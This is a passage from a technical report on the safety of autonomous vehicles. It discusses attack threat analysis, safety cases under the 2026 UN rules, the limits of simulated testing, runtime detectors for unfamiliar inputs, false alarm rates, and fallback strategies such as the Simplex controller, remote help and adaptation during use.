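A shared cause of error could also invalidate the safety case for the snow-covered lane. A snowbank that misleads the detector may also shift the match between the lidar scan and the map by the same metre, so that both indicate the same wrong lane. If such shared errors make up 5% of the detector's errors, the expected number of undetected errors rises from 1 to about 51 per million snow miles. Tests with random artificial errors could miss the problem, because the map check would still catch nearly all of those errors.

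### Why attacks have no stable failure rate

The 3/n rule also assumes that future miles will resemble past ones, and an attacker can easily make that assumption false. If nobody spoofs a fleet's lidars in 100 million miles, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.03 attacks per million miles. That bound holds only while potential attackers behave as they did before. Cheaper equipment or a political conflict can change the rate within days, and a successful attack makes imitation more likely.

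An attack's success rate isn't fixed either, because attackers can choose the location and car model where their method works best. For example, they could target the one commercial car model that was fooled by altered road signs.

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, uses threat analysis instead of a failure rate. Engineers list what needs protection, such as the accuracy of distance measurements, and rate the harm that corrupting it would cause. They then trace how an attack could happen and rate how feasible it is, usually by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access it requires. The two ratings determine a risk level. The developer can remove the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it with a stated reason.

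Sheh, Geappen and Harriss, in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, also begin by asking what needs protection, from whom, and what damage could result. They point out that attackers may want ransom or publicity, or may use a drone only to get into its owner's computer network. An organisation can therefore be wrong to assume that nobody would attack it. Motives are hard to predict, which is a good reason to rate how feasible an attack is instead of how likely it is.

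An attack that hides a pedestrian from lidar can cause severe harm. Engineers could once have rated its feasibility against a fast car as very low, but they should have raised that rating after the 60 km/h trials published in 2025, at least for lidars without pulse fingerprinting. Satellite spoofing in the Persian Gulf already affects hundreds of ships, so its feasibility doesn't need to be estimated.

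These ratings are ranks based on expert judgement, so engineers can't add them to a crash rate to get a total risk. A single new demonstration can also make them outdated. Even so, they are more useful than a precise attack rate calculated from years in which nobody attempted an attack.

### Arguments written to fit

Safety cases became central to international regulation in 2026. On 24 June, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require manufacturers to have audited safety management, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after release.

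The rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations.

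A company can write its safety case to fit the conclusion it wants, as has happened in aviation. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe. A car developer could make the same mistake, especially since the European regulation lets manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria.

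*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that engineers have to fill in and validate one common set of argument templates by hand, which may not scale to systems with many learned components. This workload may make an engineer with a deadline more likely to copy an old argument instead of checking whether it still holds.

Developers can tailor their software to a fixed test. A snow test on a single track with a known depth of snow would be objective, but a car could pass it and still follow the wrong edge on the next street. A written safety case at least gives an assessor specific assumptions to challenge, such as that the lane detector and the map check are independent. Denver, where Waymo certified its own technology, has no such safety case to examine.

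Writing a safety case can also expose gaps. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tried to build one for the hazard of delayed steering in a car that uses a large language model, and found that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 were incomplete. A safety case is much more useful if the people writing it are free to reach such a conclusion. This requires assessors who don't depend on the developer for their income, and access to failed tests as well as passed ones.

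### Simulated miles

Developers can run millions of simulated snow miles in a short time, but the upper bound on the crash rate then applies only to the simulator. Suppose a car completes 10 million simulated snow miles without a crash, which gives an upper bound of 0.3 per million. In reality, 2% of snow miles involve something the simulator can't reproduce, such as refrozen ruts. The fleet's 50,000 real snow miles include only 1,000 miles of this kind, so the upper bound there is 3,000 per million miles. This alone contributes

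0.02 × 3,000 = 60 per million miles

to the upper bound for snow driving as a whole. The simulated miles have therefore hardly improved on the original 60.

Supporters of simulation can point to the UN rules, which require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible. According to Sidley, the draft would let authorities demand demonstrations or further testing. Comparing simulated drives with real ones on the same roads would help, but it can only check the simulation for conditions that someone has recorded.

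Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving that there are none. If a simulated car follows a snowbank into the oncoming lane, engineers can recreate the situation on a track and fix the fault, even if the simulated snow was crude. The international motoring federation (FIA)'s statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* argues that the true test of these systems will come from operational experience. That is probably right for ruts and snowbanks that no simulator contains, but it means testing the systems on the public.

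## Detecting unfamiliar conditions during use and falling back safely

Testing before release can't cover every winter road condition, so a car also needs a way to detect unfamiliar conditions while it is driving. A runtime monitor is a program that does this alongside the main software, typically by scoring each input and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The developer also has to decide how the car should respond to an alarm, which is difficult because many alarms are false and stopping can itself be dangerous.

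### Four scores for unfamiliar inputs

The simplest out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags an input when the network's highest class probability is low. *VOLTA* (2026) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with showing that this probability is typically higher for inputs the network classifies correctly than for misclassified or OOD inputs. The detector misses an unfamiliar object if the network gives any class a high probability. In the earlier example, the network's raw scores for the moose were 6, 1 and 0, which gave a 99% probability of "car".

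The energy score uses the raw scores f₁, f₂ and so on before that conversion:

E = −ln(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + …)

A higher energy means a less familiar input. The moose has an energy of −6.0. Suppose a typical car gets raw scores of 12, 7 and 6. These scores differ by the same amounts as the moose's, so the highest probability is also 99%, but the car's energy is −12.0. A threshold of −9 would flag the moose and accept the car.

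This works only if unfamiliar inputs get lower raw scores overall. According to *VOLTA*, the energy is aligned in theory with how probable the input is. But adding the same number to every raw score leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does little to control the overall level of the scores. A moose that strongly activates the features the network uses for cars could score as high as a real car.

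A distance score compares the network's internal features, the list of numbers it computes just before the raw scores, with those of the training images. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance D, which measures how far the features z lie from a class average μ, relative to how much the training features varied:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, an input that differs from the average by 0.5 in both has D² = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25, and nearly all of this comes from the feature that varied less in training.

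The detector measures the distance to the nearest class, which assumes that the features of each class form a single cluster. It also can't use information that the network has discarded. If size and outline were enough to tell cars from cyclists in training, the features may not record fur or antlers, and the moose can fall within the car cluster.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) gives a standard measure of their disagreement:

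disagreement = H(average prediction) − average H(each prediction)

Here H is entropy, which is 0 when a prediction gives one class a probability of 100% and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two classes. If two networks both give a blurred shape a 50% chance of being a car and a 50% chance of being a cyclist, both terms are 0.69 and the disagreement is 0. If one network gives a 100% chance of a car and the other a 100% chance of a cyclist, the average prediction is still 50/50, but each network's own entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 0.69.

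An ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs only if its members give different answers to them. Networks trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut, such as recognizing a car by the dark road under it, and make the same mistake in snow.

### Results on driving data

Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then count how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) includes such a test of an object detector trained on BDD100K driving images, with figures from 2022. On average across two sets of unfamiliar images, the highest class probability missed 80% of unfamiliar objects, the distance score 59% and the energy 58%. With a detector trained on everyday photographs, the energy did equally well, but the distance score missed 96%. A developer therefore can't rely on a ranking of these methods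 from another dataset, and none of these error rates would be acceptable in a car.

Newer methods do much better at the narrower task of finding unknown objects on the road. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compares methods that score every pixel of a street image. The two benchmarks it uses contain obstacles from outside the 19 classes in the training data. The Obstacle Track has 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, while the 1,043 images of LostAndFound resemble the training images in lighting, camera and location. These benchmarks instead fix the share of obstacle pixels caught at 95%, and the table shows the share of ordinary pixels that each method wrongly flags at that level.

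| Method | Obstacle Track | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| Ensemble | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Density of training features | 46.4% | 10.4% |
| Highest raw score, newer network | 4.3% | 12.9% |
| PixOOD | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| RbA | 0.08% | 22.6% |

The density method is related to the distance score. The highest raw score is close to the negative of the energy, because the largest term usually dominates the sum. PixOOD compares features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, with those of each known class. RbA flags pixels that don't fit any known class, and this version was also trained on examples of other objects.

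The ensemble result probably understates how well ensembles can perform. Shoeb and colleagues describe the method as using the entropy of the average prediction, which is also high for ordinary ambiguous pixels. The disagreement formula subtracts the uncertainty that ensemble members share, so these figures are weak evidence of how well that formula would work.

RbA's results are more worrying because it was the best method on one benchmark but wrongly flagged more than a fifth of ordinary pixels on the other. Shoeb and colleagues warn that training a method on substitute objects can make it overfit to those objects. In their experiments, adding RbA reduced accuracy on the known classes by 2.5 points. They also consider the large network behind it impractical for real-time use in a car.

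The benchmarks also make the task easier than it is on the road. They count only pixels in the road area, and the Obstacle Track's threshold for judging whole objects is set using labelled obstacles, which a developer would rarely have in large numbers. Both benchmarks discard predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, so they could discard a correct detection of a 20-centimetre brick 50 metres away, which covers about 44 pixels with a camera like the one in the drone example.

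### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of a car's camera frames are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 frames, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. The share of its alarms that are right is only

95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

At ten frames a second, the detector raises a false alarm about every two seconds. Passengers would not tolerate a car that braked each time, and its developer would be tempted to suppress the alarms, much as Uber delayed its emergency braking. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% of familiar frames would make 91% of alarms correct, but the detector would still raise a false alarm every 100 seconds.

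Combining frames works much better than judging each one alone. Suppose the monitor adds one point for each flagged frame, subtracts one for each unflagged frame without going below zero, and raises an alarm at four points. If errors are independent from frame to frame, the monitor detects an unfamiliar condition after 4.4 frames on average, or less than half a second. A false alarm occurs about once in 153,000 frames, or every 4.2 hours. If the unfamiliar 1% of driving comes as one 36-second episode per hour, about four in five alarms are correct.

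Errors in real video aren't independent. A strange billboard that stays in view for three seconds can produce 30 false flags in a row, which is more than enough to set off the alarm. Developers need to measure false alarms on continuous drives, because a test on separate images can't show how often false flags occur in a row.

This points system is a simple case of CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of data. For each new measurement x, the general version updates its total S as follows:

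new S = max(0, old S + ln(g(x)/f(x)))

Here f(x) is the probability of the measurement in familiar conditions and g(x) is its probability after a change. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) applies this method to the errors of motion forecasts. Nobody has to label the data, because the car soon measures where the other road users went. However, the full error of a three-second forecast is available only three seconds later.

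In one study, forecast errors fell into a low group and a high group, and a drive could switch between them within seconds, for example at a busy junction. A single alarm threshold is therefore either not sensitive enough for easy traffic or too sensitive for difficult traffic. The study's monitor estimates which group applies and adjusts the threshold. In simulated runs that switched between the groups, its average detection delay under worst-case assumptions was 11.2 time steps, compared with 18.7 for ordinary CUSUM, and false alarms came about every 2,200 steps instead of every 1,200. Its total running time was about 5 milliseconds, compared with 39 for an ensemble.

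One of their main measures makes the monitor look better than it is. In 93% of comparisons, the monitor gave a random unfamiliar case a higher score than a random familiar one. But its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are right averaged over different thresholds, was only 0.11. The average precision of a baseline that did no better than chance was 0.008, which suggests that just under 1% of the data was unfamiliar, close to the share in the example above.

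These results also assume that the monitor has the distribution of errors after the change. In a separate comparison, the delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 steps without it. The unfamiliar cases came from deliberately altered vehicle paths, so it is unclear how well the monitor would detect ice or a pickup towed backwards.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should detect a network's errors, and that unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for them because a network can be right on some unfamiliar inputs and wrong on some familiar ones. In one example, brightening a set of small photographs reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images as out-of-distribution would discard about four correct answers for every error it prevented.

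One study tested two network designs on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, which included new classes, changes such as blur, and deliberate attacks. It then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one, including those the network mislabeled. Even with new classes, which the network can't label correctly, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, and it missed a larger share with altered images and attacks. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether they were scored on detecting unfamiliar images or the network's errors.

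On the road the gap could be much larger, because most frames are familiar. Suppose 1% of frames are unfamiliar, and a network fails on 30% of those and 2% of the rest. In 10,000 frames, it would make 30 errors on unfamiliar frames and 198 on familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch 30 of the 228 errors, or 13%.

One reply is that the system should treat an unfamiliar input with caution even if the network happens to get it right, because the developer has no evidence that it will. Hodge and colleagues apply this reasoning to safety cases, whose claims hold only inside the operational design domain (ODD). The argument is convincing for a blizzard but less so for a slightly brighter image, since a car that stops for every harmless change is of little use.

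Another reply is to use several monitors with different purposes. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), including Guérin, tested this on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. An appearance monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with the training data. A third checked whether the network's features resembled those of correct detections.

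The network made an error in 20% of 2,212 synthetic images of new runways. Together, the monitors caught 48% of these errors, but they also wrongly rejected 31% of all the images. Dario and colleagues take the gain from combining the monitors as evidence that they complement each other. However, including correct rejections, the monitors rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The feature monitor alone did better relative to chance, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images.

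With heavy artificial noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The appearance monitor rejected every image, while the feature monitor caught only 6% of the errors, probably because the noise also disrupted the features it relied on. In the heaviest artificial fog, the network was still right on 71% of images, but the appearance monitor rejected 95%. Such a monitor detects that conditions have changed, but not whether the change causes errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

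*VOLTA* notes that many methods detect unfamiliar inputs better than the highest class probability does, but are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on familiar inputs. The highest class probability may therefore be worth keeping as an error monitor, alongside a separate out-of-distribution detector.

### Slowing down and reweighting sensors

Before release, developers have to plan the response to an alarm. Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that specifies what to do immediately, how to assess the alarm's impact and how to correct the cause.

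The mildest response is to slow down. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the braking distance on packed snow from 49 metres to 18. This helps if the car detects hazards late, but much less if it doesn't detect them at all or responds wrongly to what it detects. Waymo's car in San Antonio, for example, slowed down for floodwater and then drove into it.

When only one sensor is affected, the car can rely more on the others. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, do this separately for each region of the camera image and lidar scan. Their network predicts a variance V for each region, which is high where the data looks unreliable, and multiplies the region's influence by

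e^(−ηV)

where η controls how strongly the network discounts unreliable regions. With η = 1, a region with a variance of 0.1 keeps 90% of its influence, while one with a variance of 3 keeps 5%. If mud covers one corner of the lens, the car can ignore that corner and still use the traffic light in another part of the image.

Tao and colleagues trained the network on inputs with 13 kinds of artificial fault, including mud, glare and a blocked section of the lidar scan, each paired with a map of the damage. They report better driving than with the comparison methods, but only in simulation. The reliability estimate comes from a neural network, so it can also fail on faults unlike those in its training. A false outline of a car in the lidar scan might keep its full influence if it doesn't look damaged, so the autonomous car would still need the consistency checks described for spoofed signals.

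### A simpler controller

A more drastic response is to hand control to a simpler program. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally operates the system. A decision module switches to a simple, verified controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover. Engineers don't have to prove that the complex controller is safe, which makes the design attractive when that controller is a neural network.

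Suppose the simple controller only brakes in a straight line. With a half-second delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 21 metres to stop on dry asphalt. The complex controller can drive freely as long as the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. On packed snow, the car needs 56 metres. If the decision module still uses the dry-asphalt distance, it switches to the simple controller at 21 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 42 km/h, even though both controllers worked as designed.

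Simplex also depends on perception. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, nothing triggers the decision module to switch to the backup. A backup is much more useful if it has its own sensors and a different detection method. The Volvo in the Tempe crash had a separate emergency braking system, but it was off while Uber's system drove.

### Remote help

Remote help is more flexible than a fixed backup because a worker can interpret a situation that the software was never designed for. However, it only works if workers can keep up with the requests. If every car in the invented fleet of 800 described earlier raised a false alarm every 4.2 hours, workers would receive about three false requests a minute, which 20 people could easily handle if each request took one minute. But a snowstorm could set off the monitors in hundreds of cars at once and create the same kind of queue as the San Francisco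 power cut.

A self-driving car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without remote help. It needs a safe way to wait for a remote worker's answer, and the worker can make mistakes, as happened with a school bus in Austin.

### When stopping is dangerous

On a quiet street, a car usually reaches a minimal risk condition by pulling over, which is much harder on a freeway. A car travelling at 110 km/h that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², needs about 15 seconds and 233 metres to stop. If it is heading for the shoulder, it has to find a gap in the traffic during that time, possibly using the same perception system that triggered the alarm.

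Stopping in the lane avoids the lane change but leaves an obstacle for traffic behind. Suppose a driver approaches at 110 km/h on packed snow and can see 200 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver would cover 46 metres before braking, need another 238 to stop, and hit the stopped car at about 65 km/h. Continuing slowly to the next exit may be safer if the automated car can still follow its lane.

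The right choice also depends on how often alarms are correct. Suppose driving on has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious crash if the alarm is right and none if it is false, while stopping on the freeway always carries a 1 in 10,000 risk. Stopping is then safer only if the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being right. The single-frame detector's alarms, which are right 16% of the time, barely meet this condition. On a quiet street, where stopping might carry a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, a chance of just over 0.1% would be enough. The same alarm can therefore justify stopping on one road and only slowing down on another.

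An aeroplane can't stop in the air, because its wings need airspeed to produce lift. If a monitor rejects the runway images during an approach, the aircraft can climb away and try again. This uses fuel, and if fog caused the rejection, the next approach may fail too. The aircraft then needs another way to land, such as radio guidance, or enough fuel to reach an airport with clear weather.

An aircraft that loses its satellite position can fall back on inertial sensors, but those in the earlier example drifted by about 180 metres in ten minutes. That error is acceptable at cruising height but far too large for landing on a runway 45 metres wide. A small drone has more options because it can hover, but its battery limits how long it can wait, and landing immediately could put it on a busy road or in a lake.

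### Adapting during use

A car could adjust its network to the new conditions instead of falling back. Tamang and colleagues distinguish transfer learning, which uses labelled examples from the new conditions, from domain adaptation, which can use unlabelled ones. A car in a snowstorm collects thousands of unlabelled images within minutes, so it could in principle use domain adaptation while driving.

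The mildest form of adaptation changes only how the network scales its features. Many networks subtract a feature's training average and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature related to brightness had an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in training, and snow raises the average to 0.7. An ordinary patch of road then gets a value of (0.7 − 0.4)/0.1 = 3, which was rare in training. If the car recomputes the average from recent frames, the value returns to 0.

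Scaling the network's data with a recent average needs no labels and is easy to undo, but it assumes that the weather caused any change in the average. If the car waits behind a white lorry for a minute, the average describes the lorry. When the lorry moves away, the network scales the street incorrectly until the average catches up.

Stronger methods change the network's weights, often using its own predictions as labels. Shoeb and colleagues describe one called ATTA, which first checks whether the whole scene has changed, for example because of the weather, and adapts the network only if it has. It then searches the adapted output for unknown objects. This should stop the detector from flagging an entire snowy street and hiding the one real obstacle among the false alarms.

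On the Obstacle Track, ATTA, which adapts the model during use, wrongly flagged 2.8% of ordinary pixels, compared with 16.6% for a method that uses the highest class probability. PixOOD, which relies on features from a general-purpose network, flagged only 0.3%. ATTA also nearly doubles the computing time. The methods differ in more than adaptation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. Still, it gives developers little reason to choose adaptation over better pretrained features.

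Learning from corrupted input can make the network worse. One common method lowers the entropy of the network's predictions, which makes them more confident whether or not they are correct. Suppose slush on the lens leads a network to give a kerb a 60% probability of being road. Raising that probability to 99% lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.06, so the method reinforces the mistake. The network may still treat kerbs as road after the slush melts. The motion check in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* is meant to catch such errors. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by repeatedly showing the car misleading images.

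Adaptation also weakens the evidence in the safety case, because the network on the road is no longer the one the developer tested. A fleet of 800 cars that adapt separately could soon have 800 different networks. A developer can limit how far the weights may change and restore the original network after each storm. A slower method that is easier to check is to have the cars only collect data. Engineers then label the data, retrain the network and test the result before updating the cars.

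Whichever detection method a developer chooses, the monitor should probably keep a fixed reference for what counts as familiar. If it continually updates that reference, a lens that gets slightly dirtier every day may never set off an alarm.
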